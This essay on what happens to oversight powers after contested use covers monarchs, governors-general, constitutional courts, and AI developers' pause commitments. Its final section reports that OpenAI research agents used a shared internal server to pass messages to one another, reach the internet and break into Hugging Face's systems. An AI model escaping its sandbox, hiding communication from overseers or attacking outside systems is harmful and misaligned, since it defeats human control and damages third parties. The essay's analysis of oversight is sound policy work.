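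A monarch's refusal can still block a bill where ministers can't bypass it. Royal Central reports that the Prince of Monaco recently stopped a bill by declining to promulgate it. Monaco's government answers to the prince, not to the elected council, so it had no reason to declare him unable to reign.

### A dismissal that stood

On 11 November 1975 Australia's governor-general, Sir John Kerr, who represented the monarch, dismissed the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, and made the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, caretaker prime minister. Whitlam's Labor government had a majority in the lower house but not in the Senate. On 16 October Fraser had announced that his senators would hold up supply, the money needed to run the government, until Whitlam called an election. Whitlam had refused. Fraser's coalition won the election on 13 December in a landslide (Madden and Laing, 2025, *The dismissal*).

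Kerr's decision could easily have failed. Twomey points out in *Harry Evans and 1975* that if Kerr had dissolved parliament before supply passed, he would have caused the financial crisis he was trying to prevent. The Senate passed supply that afternoon, partly because Labor's leaders there had not yet heard that Whitlam was out of office.

Resistance outside parliament was considerable. *The Dismissal from below* (Bongiorno and Watson, 2025) describes a violent demonstration in Melbourne and a day of protest on which unions called out on strike about 400,000 workers there alone. But Bob Hawke, who led both the national union federation and the Labor Party organisation, opposed a general strike. The president of a federation of public servants' unions urged federal staff to keep working, arguing that they should serve any government impartially.

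Kerr therefore had two advantages that OpenAI's directors lacked. Public servants kept working under the government's new leader, and Kerr's angriest opponents had an election to fight, which many of them expected to be close. Voters then endorsed the result, though not necessarily the way Kerr had brought it about.

Kerr himself fared badly, resigning in 1977 and spending years abroad. Gareth Evans, attorney-general in a later Labor government, remembers him in The Australian's *Never say never to a new constitutional crisis* (2025) as "a figure of derision", though partly because of his personal failings. In *A repeat of Whitlam’s 1975 sacking is unlikely but not impossible*, Grattan (2025) considers the most damaging charge to be that Kerr deceived Whitlam instead of warning him. Kerr had feared that if he warned Whitlam, Whitlam would ask the Queen to remove him. OpenAI's directors kept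 quiet for a similar reason, and in both cases the secrecy became a main complaint against the overseers.

A successful use of a power can deter later holders from using it again by showing them the personal harm they could suffer. Suppose a governor-general values ending a deadlock at 5 and puts the expected harm to himself at 2. He acts. His successor, having seen what happened to Kerr, puts the harm at 8 and does not act, even if she is certain that her decision would stand. The earlier worked example left out this harm, so winning only made an overseer more credible. A prime minister who knows about the harm can take the threat of dismissal less seriously, however sure he is that a dismissal would succeed.

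Nobody has changed the written power. The Parliamentary Education Office's *Could the dismissal occur again or have changes been made to stop* confirms that a governor-general could still dismiss a government. Evans wanted to remove the power, or at least write down the rules for using it, but found too little support for the national referendum that either change required. In 1977, Australians did approve one narrower change, which required state governments to fill an empty Senate seat with someone from the party that had won it. State governments had helped Fraser by filling two empty Labor seats with people from outside the party.

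Evans thinks that Kerr's fate has been a warning to later governors-general, and that politicians have learned how badly voters may react if they use an unelected official against a government. Grattan writes that the events "inoculated the system" against a repeat. *How the Senate has changed since 1975* (2025), an analysis on the election website The Tally Room, disputes this. It notes that smaller parties now hold the balance of power in the Senate, so the main opposition party has seldom been able to block supply by itself, and argues that an opposition with the numbers to do so might well try again.

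A governor-general has little reason to dismiss a prime minister who has a majority in the lower house and money to govern. No deadlock over supply has occurred since 1975, so the absence of a dismissal in those fifty years is little evidence that a governor-general would not dare to use the power again. After Labor won the 2007 election, the defeated coalition kept its Senate majority until mid-2008 and did not block supply. This is only weak evidence that the events of 1975 deterred it, because forcing a popular new government back to the voters would have been foolish anyway.

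### Two courts that came back

Russia's Constitutional Court lost its most important fight two years after the Russian parliament set it up in 1991. *Why politicians want constitutional courts* (Thorson, 2004) describes the unusual freedom the court had under its rules. It could take up a question without waiting for anyone to bring a case, and many politicians and citizens could bring one. In September 1993 President Boris Yeltsin dissolved parliament by decree, and the court ruled, on its own initiative, that he had broken the constitution. In October Yeltsin sent tanks against the parliament building and suspended the court.

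Yeltsin neither abolished the court nor filled it with allies. Thorson gives three reasons: foreign governments were watching, the judges had supporters in the legislature and among Yeltsin's own lawyers, and the public still favoured having a constitutional court. Yet in a January 1993 survey that Epstein and colleagues cite, only 10 per cent of Russians said they trusted this one, against 23 per cent for the president. This suggests that an institution can survive low public trust if enough people still want an institution of that kind.

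The 13 original judges kept their seats, and Yeltsin failed to remove Valerii Zorkin, who had led the court against him. But the new constitution enlarged the court to 19 judges. Yeltsin nominated the six new judges, and the upper house of parliament had to approve them, according to The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Empowers but Limits Court*. The new judges would serve 12 years, while the old ones could stay until 65.

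The court could no longer rule on political parties or on whether officials had acted constitutionally, but it gained the right to give binding interpretations of the constitution. It also lost the power to start cases. Thorson writes that the court kept this power, citing a clause about "legislative initiative", but in Russian law that phrase normally means a right to propose bills to parliament, not to open a case against the president.

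The court began work again in early 1995 with few cases, although The Moscow Times' *Court Joins War of Reason Over Force* reported Zorkin's figure of about 17,000 complaints a year before the suspension. It soon had plenty to choose from. According to Epstein and colleagues, about 15,000 petitions arrived between 1994 and 1996 and the judges decided 39, so they could avoid almost any dispute they thought too dangerous. They had been less careful before the suspension. Of the 29 rulings from 1992 and 1993 that Epstein and colleagues classified, 18 were about how to divide power between president and parliament or between Moscow and the regions. At least one judge dissented in 11 of those 18.

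In July 1995 the reopened court largely upheld the decrees Yeltsin had used to wage war in Chechnya. But in 1998 it issued a ruling he disliked, and he said he had to comply because "there's nothing more one can do". The theory that courts build authority case by case would predict this for a court that had learned to choose its disputes. Its rulings had more effect than before, although it had less formal power to confront a president.

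The recovery did not last. Zorkin became chairman again in 2003. Under him the court approved the annexation of Crimea in 2014 and, in 2020, constitutional amendments that allowed President Vladimir Putin to seek two more terms. The amendments also let the president ask the upper house to dismiss judges, and they reduced the size of the court, which now has 11 seats according to CJCA, an association of constitutional courts. Trochev thinks a court needs a capable state, but such a state can also silence the court. Putin weakened almost every institution that could have opposed him, so the defeat of 1993 does not explain all of the court's decline.

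Pakistan's Supreme Court became much bolder after a similar defeat. In March 2007 General Pervez Musharraf, the president and head of the army, suspended the chief justice, Iftikhar Chaudhry, for alleged misconduct. Chaudhry had stopped the sale of a state steel company and pressed the security agencies about people who had disappeared. He refused to resign. Lawyers boycotted the courts and marched in his support, and in July his fellow judges reinstated him.

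That November the court was about to decide whether Musharraf could lawfully serve another term. He declared an emergency and demanded a new oath from the judges. Chaudhry and about 60 other judges lost their posts. Musharraf resigned in August 2008, but the next president, Asif Ali Zardari, delayed reinstating Chaudhry. Zardari had benefited from an amnesty for corruption charges that an independent court might strike down. In March 2009 lawyers and the opposition leader, Nawaz Sharif, began a mass march to the capital, and the government agreed to reinstate Chaudhry before they arrived.

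Within nine months the restored court had ruled that the 2007 emergency was illegal, removed judges who had taken office under it, and struck down the amnesty. The prime minister, Yousaf Raza Gilani, then refused to ask the Swiss authorities to reopen a case against Zardari. In 2012 the court convicted Gilani of contempt and ruled that he could no longer hold office.

The way each court returned helps to explain the difference. Russia's judges had watched the president who suspended them use tanks to win. They came back through a bargain among politicians, and he was still in power and had nominated a third of their colleagues. Chaudhry returned because a crowd forced a reluctant government to reinstate him, and the general who had removed him was no longer in power. He had good reason to think that the crowd would return if anyone moved against him again.

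But Chaudhry retired in 2013, and the court's popular support did not last. In 2017 the court disqualified Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, who had helped lead the march to restore it. In October 2024, when his brother Shehbaz was prime minister, parliament amended the constitution to let a committee of its own members choose the chief justice from the three most senior judges. In November 2025 another amendment moved constitutional cases to a new court. Supporters of such changes complained, correctly, that judges had repeatedly removed elected leaders, though the complaint also suited politicians who wanted a weaker court. In Epstein and colleagues' model, the court had for years ruled outside what politicians would tolerate, and it eventually lost to a parliamentary majority large enough to amend the constitution.

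### Threats and contests in larger numbers

Famous cases can mislead because people remember the most dramatic ones, and because the overseers and those they oversaw had already chosen which disputes to pursue. Two studies cover many more contests, though of different kinds.

Tom Clark (2009), in *The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy*, collected the bills to curb the US courts that members of Congress introduced between 1877 and 2006. Such bills might restrict the kinds of cases judges can hear or make it harder for them to strike down a law. Almost none passed, but Clark found that the Supreme Court struck down fewer federal laws when members introduced more of these bills.

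Clark had also interviewed justices and their former clerks, and he used what they told him to model how bills that nobody expects to become law could still influence the court. In the model, justices care about the court's public standing but can't observe it perfectly. Members of Congress are closer to voters, so justices take many hostile bills as a sign that the public is losing patience. They then hold back to avoid a ruling that people might ignore.

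The pattern is consistent with that account but doesn't prove it, because justices may respond directly to the same public anger that prompts the bills. The events of 1937 show how hard it is to separate these causes. President Franklin Roosevelt proposed adding justices to a court that had struck down parts of his economic programme. Congress never adopted his plan, but the court began to uphold laws of the kind it had previously rejected. The justice whose vote decided the first of these cases had cast it in private before Roosevelt announced the plan, although the court's change looked like a retreat under threat.

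Later work suggests that this caution varies among justices. Alyx Mark and Michael Zilis (2019), in *The Conditional Effectiveness of Legislative Threats*, found that attacks in Congress changed the behaviour of some justices and not others. On a court that often divides five to four, one cautious justice can be enough to save a law. An attack on a board or committee could likewise succeed by frightening a single member whose vote is decisive.

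Evidence from companies comes from proxy contests, in which dissatisfied shareholders ask the others to replace some or all of a company's directors. Here the shareholders oversee the directors. In *Shareholder Democracy in Play*, Vyacheslav Fos and Margarita Tsoutsoura (2014) studied what happened to the sitting directors' careers in all US proxy contests from 1996 to 2010, including those that the challengers lost or abandoned.

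Fos and Tsoutsoura compared directors who had to face challengers with colleagues on the same board who did not. They used staggered boards, on which only some of the directors, usually a third, stand for election each year. The timetable is fixed long before a contest begins, so which directors face the challengers is largely luck. A simple comparison with directors at other companies would be unfair, because challengers pick companies that are doing badly, and directors of such companies might lose positions anyway.

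The directors who faced a challenge lost more seats, both at the company in dispute and at other companies. Shareholders at the other companies had taken no part in the contest, so the directors must have lost those seats because their reputations suffered or because they chose to step back. Fos and Tsoutsoura estimated that the typical director lost between $1.3 million and $2.9 million in income by retirement.

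A challenge can thus hurt the overseen party even if it doesn't remove them, which weakens the idea that a failed challenge only shows people that resistance works. A director who expects a contest to cost more than a million dollars has reason to settle with shareholders early. But the harm depends on other employers thinking less of someone who has faced a challenge, and Microsoft's offer to Altman shows that they may not.

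### What separated recovery from loss

The cases differ most in what happened to the written power and in what the next holder dared to do with it.

| Contested use | Did the written power survive? | Did the overseers keep their seats? | Did anyone use the power again? | Did the overseen party comply afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords, 1909 | No; a power of delay replaced the veto | Yes | Yes, in its weaker form | Often, through compromise |
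| Grand Duke Henri, 2008 | No | Yes, until 2025 | No longer possible | Parliament enacted the law without his approval |
| King Baudouin, 1990 | Yes | Yes, after a two-day suspension | No; his successor objected privately and then signed | Ministers bypassed him |
| John Kerr, 1975 | Yes | Until he resigned in 1977 | No, but no similar deadlock arose | Yes |
| Russia's Constitutional Court, 1993 | In part; it lost some powers and gained others | Yes, alongside six new judges | Yes, cautiously | Largely, in the later 1990s |
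| Pakistan's Supreme Court, 2007 | Yes, until 2024 and 2025 | Chaudhry lost his and regained it in 2009 | Yes, boldly | Sometimes; Gilani refused and lost office |

How hard the rules were to rewrite, and whether the people able to rewrite them agreed, mattered more than public anger in determining who lost a power for good. Kerr angered far more people than Henri did, but Henri lost his power and Kerr's successors kept theirs. Luxembourg's parliament was nearly unanimous and could act within months. Australian reformers needed a referendum that they expected to lose. In Belgium, a change would have required an election and two-thirds majorities, and would have come long after the crisis had passed.

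Some overseers were also protected because the governments they checked needed them. Thorson argues that Russian politicians created a constitutional court to show that they were democrats, and Yeltsin had even more need to show this after he shelled the parliament. Russia also needed someone to settle disputes between the central government and the regions. Luxembourg's lawmakers, by contrast, gained nothing from a Grand Duke who could refuse their bills. Meta's Oversight Board has lost some of this protection as the company's need for outside approval has declined.

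Courts, unlike monarchs and governors-general, can also rebuild their authority through small cases, an advantage that has little to do with popularity. Russia's judges could show that politicians obeyed them in minor disputes before they tried a major one. A king who may only sign or refuse has no lesser version of his power to use first, and neither does a governor-general who can dismiss a prime minister. The Lords acquired a milder power only because Parliament took the severe one away, and they have used it ever since. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's safety committee is better placed than its old board, because the committee can ask for an extra test or a short delay before it has to halt a release.

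Support from lawyers was decisive in restoring Chaudhry to office in Pakistan. They were organised, the courts could not function normally without them, and his removal gave them a simple demand that people with very different politics could share. But their support could not protect the office indefinitely. Both courts' recoveries depended on the balance of political forces and eroded when it shifted. The strongest example of a lasting change in either direction is still the Lords' loss of their veto, which has survived because a statute established it and no later majority has wanted to undo it.

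### How far companies resemble states

The comparison with companies is weakest where people can leave. Australian public servants who disliked Fraser could not take the government's work elsewhere and continue it under Whitlam, but OpenAI's staff could have done something very similar within days. A constitution also binds people who never agreed to it, and courts or police can usually enforce its rules. A company's board depends much more on staff and investors choosing to stay. We should therefore expect corporate reversals to happen faster and to rely less on changing the written rules.

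Companies can also rewrite many of their rules much more easily. A board can often do so at one meeting, unless it has bound itself to an outside party, as OpenAI did with California. Without such an agreement, a corporate overseer is closer to Luxembourg's Grand Duke than to Belgium's king. Corporate overseers also have less time. Russia's court needed about three years after it reopened to show that the president would obey a ruling he disliked. An AI developer can release several generations of models in that time, so a committee that rebuilds its authority through small decisions may still have too little when it has to make a large one.

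The effect on the people who hold the power carries over best from governments to other organizations. A director deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive, like a governor-general deciding whether to dismiss a prime minister, can look up what happened to the last person who tried. The lesson doesn't depend on the size of the institution or on whether a constitution or a charter grants the power.

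Democracies can also settle disputes through a general election, for which most companies have no exact equivalent. British voters decided the fate of the 1909 budget, and Australian voters chose between Whitlam and Fraser a month after the dismissal. Both votes gave the losing side a reason to accept the result. The nearest equivalent in an ordinary company is a proxy contest, which shareholders decide by vote. At OpenAI in November 2023, nobody could call such a vote because the nonprofit had no shareholders and its directors chose their own successors.

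## Pause commitments changed before they were used

When an AI developer promises to pause its own work, no electorate or shareholder vote decides whether it must keep the promise. Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company's own staff checked for signs of danger, and its board could change what the policy required if they found any. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026. It is not known to have ever paused under that promise, so it appears to have given up the power before any contested use.

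### Who controls the promise

Before a pause can happen, someone has to detect the danger sign and declare that it has appeared. Someone may also be able to grant an exception or rewrite the rule. A company that does all of this itself has several ways to avoid a pause.

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to test a model every time its "effective compute" grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. The tests were supposed to give warning before the model reached the real danger level. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, training had to stop. Anthropic could restart by putting the safeguards in place, or by deciding that the test had been too cautious, writing a new one and updating the policy. The second option was reasonable because early tests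 were crude, but it let the company end a pause by changing the test.

A company also decides what needs testing. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over whether Google should have run new tests after an update. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. In its framework, Google promises new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing tests covered it, and later added that extra tests had confirmed it was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspected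 that Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

It is harder for a company to declare that a danger sign has appeared when doing so would hurt the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Unlike the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, who lacks information, a company that oversees itself has the information but also has a reason not to look at it too closely.

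A company can make an exception to a commitment by interpreting it narrowly. According to Gallagher, Elon Musk's company xAI announced in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

The most complete way for a company to escape a pause commitment is to rewrite it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025, let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board had to approve them "in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust", a body outside the company's management that also receives its safety reports. Those rules governed the February 2026 change, so the board had to approve it,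 and the trust had a right to be consulted but could not veto it.

California law did little to make pause commitments harder to rewrite. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Before the requirement took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and without binding safeguards. The pause promise stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. Even breaching the compliance framework would cost Anthropic at most $1 million per violation. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document about its legal duties that May, but said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

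### The texts side by side

The promises differ most in what they allow when a rival is less careful.

| Text | When work must stop | Who decides | Effect of a careless rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | When the company can build more capable models faster than it can protect them | Anthropic, using its own tests | None, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | When a model in training needs stricter security than Anthropic has ready | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic might lower the safeguards it requires |
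| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | When Anthropic has a clear lead, or all close rivals have strong safeguards, and its own case for safety falls short | The same two people; the board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on comparison with rivals | No duty to delay if that rival is close behind or ahead |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | When a model reaches the Critical level and OpenAI has not specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, whom the Safety Advisory Group advises and the Safety and Security Committee oversees | OpenAI may adjust its requirements under four conditions |

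In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". To avoid a "race to the bottom", it ruled out using rivals' dangerous models as an excuse not to pause. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would have consulted governments before using this exception.

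Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024, sixteen months before it dropped the pause. GovAI points out that the new wording applied if any other developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because its models would add little risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, while version 1.0 had printed the pause promise in bold on its second page.

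OpenAI's pause rule applies to models at its highest danger level, Critical. OpenAI (2023) introduced the Preparedness Framework that December as "a living document", a phrase Anthropic also uses for its policy. The first version already barred further development of a model that remained Critical after safeguards. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that reaches this level until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". One way a model can reach Critical is by speeding up AI research to five times its 2024 pace for several months.

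The restart condition in that sentence is weak because OpenAI can meet it by writing a standard. Elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, so a written standard alone should not be enough, but OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the revised framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally did not state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. The halt rule had its first serious test on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*).

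OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but these conditions make it narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception, which did not require Anthropic to remain safer than the rival.

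Both companies had also made a voluntary promise to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to set their own risk thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Anthropic's 2026 policy fits awkwardly with that promise, because it lets the company go ahead with a model whose risks it considers significant if it judges that the model adds little to the danger from other developers' models.

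### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delaying both development and deployment in two situations. Each applies only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then be able to argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

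Neither promise covers the case that worries people most, in which Anthropic has no clear lead and even one competitor is careless. For example, if two careful competitors and one careless one were all about to build highly capable models, Anthropic would have no duty to delay. Anthropic also judges the evidence about its competitors itself, and it acknowledges that it will often not have enough.

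Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April 2026, stated that the company remained free to pause in other situations. Under the current wording, in version 3.4 of 8 July, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. That leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic. Since version 3.2, the trust can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The trust will therefore probably know more about the risks, but it still can't order a pause.

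A developer can also narrow a pause rule by redefining the condition that triggers it. Version 3.4 changed the definition of "highly capable", on which both of Anthropic's remaining promises depend. Anthropic decided that progress would not count as dramatically accelerated if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it by as much, leaving the overall pace constant. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might just continue. The reasoning is sensible, but the change makes the condition harder to meet. The same version cut the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August.

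### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do together. If one pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and its influence on policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

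The argument depends on how much a careful developer reduces the risk from its rivals by staying in the race. Suppose its own models add 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and its rivals would add 6 without its influence. If its research and lobbying cut the rivals' share by a fifth, to 4.8, the total is 5.8. If it pauses and loses that influence, the total is 6, so pausing slightly raises the risk. But if it would cut their share by only a tenth, the total with it in the race is 6.4, and it should pause. Staying in the race is safer only if it cuts the rivals' share by more than one sixth. Nobody can measure this influence well, and the company making the estimate profits if it is high.

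Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have prompted collective action. They expect a much weaker reaction to a report that describes a high risk and then defends the release. In the example, if a pause led governments to impose rules that cut the rivals' share by just 5 per cent, the total would fall to 5.7, and pausing would be better after all.

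Anthropic also had more practical reasons. It had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't use those tests to show that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Under version 2.2, the company had to treat a model it couldn't clear as if it had crossed the threshold, so this uncertainty would have triggered expensive safeguards early.

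Some of the later safeguards might have been impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

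Other developers shared the worry about acting alone. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Williams and Freund reply that if Anthropic believes this, it should campaign harder for regulation than it has. It could also have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as setting a minimum budget for its safety goals or requiring the board's approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

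### Was the promise ever a constraint?

Critics think a promise dropped as it starts to bind was never a constraint. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. After the change, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

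Others had believed Anthropic's commitment to pause, partly because Anthropic encouraged them to. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in responsible scaling policies, called the commitment perhaps "the most notable aspect" of Anthropic's policy. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects this and other exchanges in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks these assurances helped the staff by making it more acceptable to work at Anthropic.

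Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were and had not promised that they would never move. That is consistent with the letter of the policy, which always allowed the board to change it. But people who hear that a company has committed to pause usually assume it won't remove the commitment when a pause becomes likely.

The timing gives the critics some support. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6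 anyway, and crossing the old threshold would have required only the written case, not a pause. Complying with the rule was therefore beginning to take more work, but there is no public evidence that a pause was imminent.

The policy did sometimes constrain Anthropic. The company says it led to better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic activated these filters and stronger security measures in May 2025, before it was certain that its models required them, and kept both in version 3.0 of the policy. Like Meta with its Oversight Board, Anthropic complied when the burden was bearable and changed the arrangement before the burden became severe.

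### Replacing an unkeepable rule openly

A middle view is that Anthropic should not have made the promise but was right to withdraw it openly. Writers at GovAI saw three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise and relied on the exception for careless rivals, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and offered something in exchange. They preferred the third option, although their first reaction to the new policy had been negative.

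In exchange, Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report that covers some models it uses only internally and explains why it decided to go ahead. These reports could embarrass the company if it took an indefensible risk, but Anthropic writes them itself and must get an outside review only in limited circumstances.

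Even harsh critics accept part of this view. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, and thought this showed more integrity than silently breaking them later. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. Both still want Anthropic to lose trust over the change, because otherwise companies could benefit from making a promise and cancel it before they had to keep it.

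### Is it better to rewrite a rule or to use it and lose?

How much trust a company loses by rewriting its rule depends on what observers believed before. Yudkowsky had no confidence to lose. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, which is one reason the change worried them less than others. Those who had relied on the promise lost the most confidence, including some who had used it to judge whether to support the company.

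Suppose observers think there is a 60 per cent chance that a company sincerely intends to pause. They expect a sincere company to rewrite its rule in advance 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because the rule is unworkable, and an insincere one to do so 80 per cent of the time. If the company rewrites the rule, their estimate of the chance that it is sincere falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.32), or 36 per cent. Now suppose the company rewrites the rule just before the danger sign is likely to appear, when a sincere company would do so only 10 per cent of the time and an insincere one still 80 per cent. Their estimate then falls from 60 to about 16 per cent.

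Now suppose the company keeps the rule and the danger sign appears. A sincere company starts to pause 90 per cent of the time, but investors or staff force it to give up in half of those cases. An insincere company starts to pause 20 per cent of the time and gives up in 90 per cent of those cases. If observers see a pause begin and then collapse, their belief in the company's sincerity rises from 60 to about 79 per cent. An insincere company seldom starts a costly pause, so starting one counts for more than giving up. On these numbers, observers trust the intentions of a company that tries to pause and fails more than those of a company that never tries.

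The result depends on the pause being expensive. A one-week delay to a model the company didn't need would prove almost nothing. Observers would also learn that pressure can break a pause, so they might trust the company's intentions more but its ability to carry them out less. Investors would learn this too and push harder next time, as in the reputation models, where one retreat leads to further challenges.

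Even after a failed pause, staff would have practised stopping a training run, and outsiders would know who had objected and what they had threatened. Weingast's theory suggests that supporters might also use a visible breach to agree on what they would resist next time. Anthropic's rewrite led to an argument about what "commitment" means, but it did not show whether a leading developer can stop when it intends to.

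The rewrite may also have done more damage outside Anthropic than a failed pause would have. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund fear that some will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like Anthropic's risk reports. A company that tried to pause and failed would give others a weaker excuse, because it would have treated the rule as binding.

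## The first pauses: OpenAI's Astra models in 2026

Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause before having to keep it. OpenAI still had a rule on halting development in the summer of 2026, when its own models gave it reason to stop. Forlini (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused any AI development over a safety concern. By late October, OpenAI had paused some of its training twice and cancelled the planned release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

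### A repair and a restart in July

The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol repeated part of the attack. Astra, still in development, was not involved.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to training runs that began in May and June. OpenAI ran each agent (a copy of a model working on a task) on an isolated virtual computer but let it fetch software from a shared internal server. The agents discovered that they could use this server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

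One team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server, but the leaders who handled the problem did not know about the messages. Staff removed exposed passwords, rebuilt the server and let cybersecurity tests resume. By 8 July the agents had internet access and a message board again, and over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, when an alert flagged unusual activity on its network.

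OpenAI had already stopped and restarted some of this work once. It repaired the server without finding out what the agents had been using it for, and the agents did far more harm after the restart than before.

### What stopped and what continued

After the breach, OpenAI stopped all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

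OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a model a high score on the tasks it attempts, for the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI did not answer reporters who asked when the pause began, according to Shepparton News. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways*, places it in July, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, places it in August.

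Separately, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

| What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | From the July breach until each kind of work met new controls | Work that OpenAI had cleared |
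| Reinforcement learning on the latest models for release | Two weeks | Other research and work on customer products |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | From 7 August, with much of it still on hold on 18 August | Astra training and tests that met the rules |
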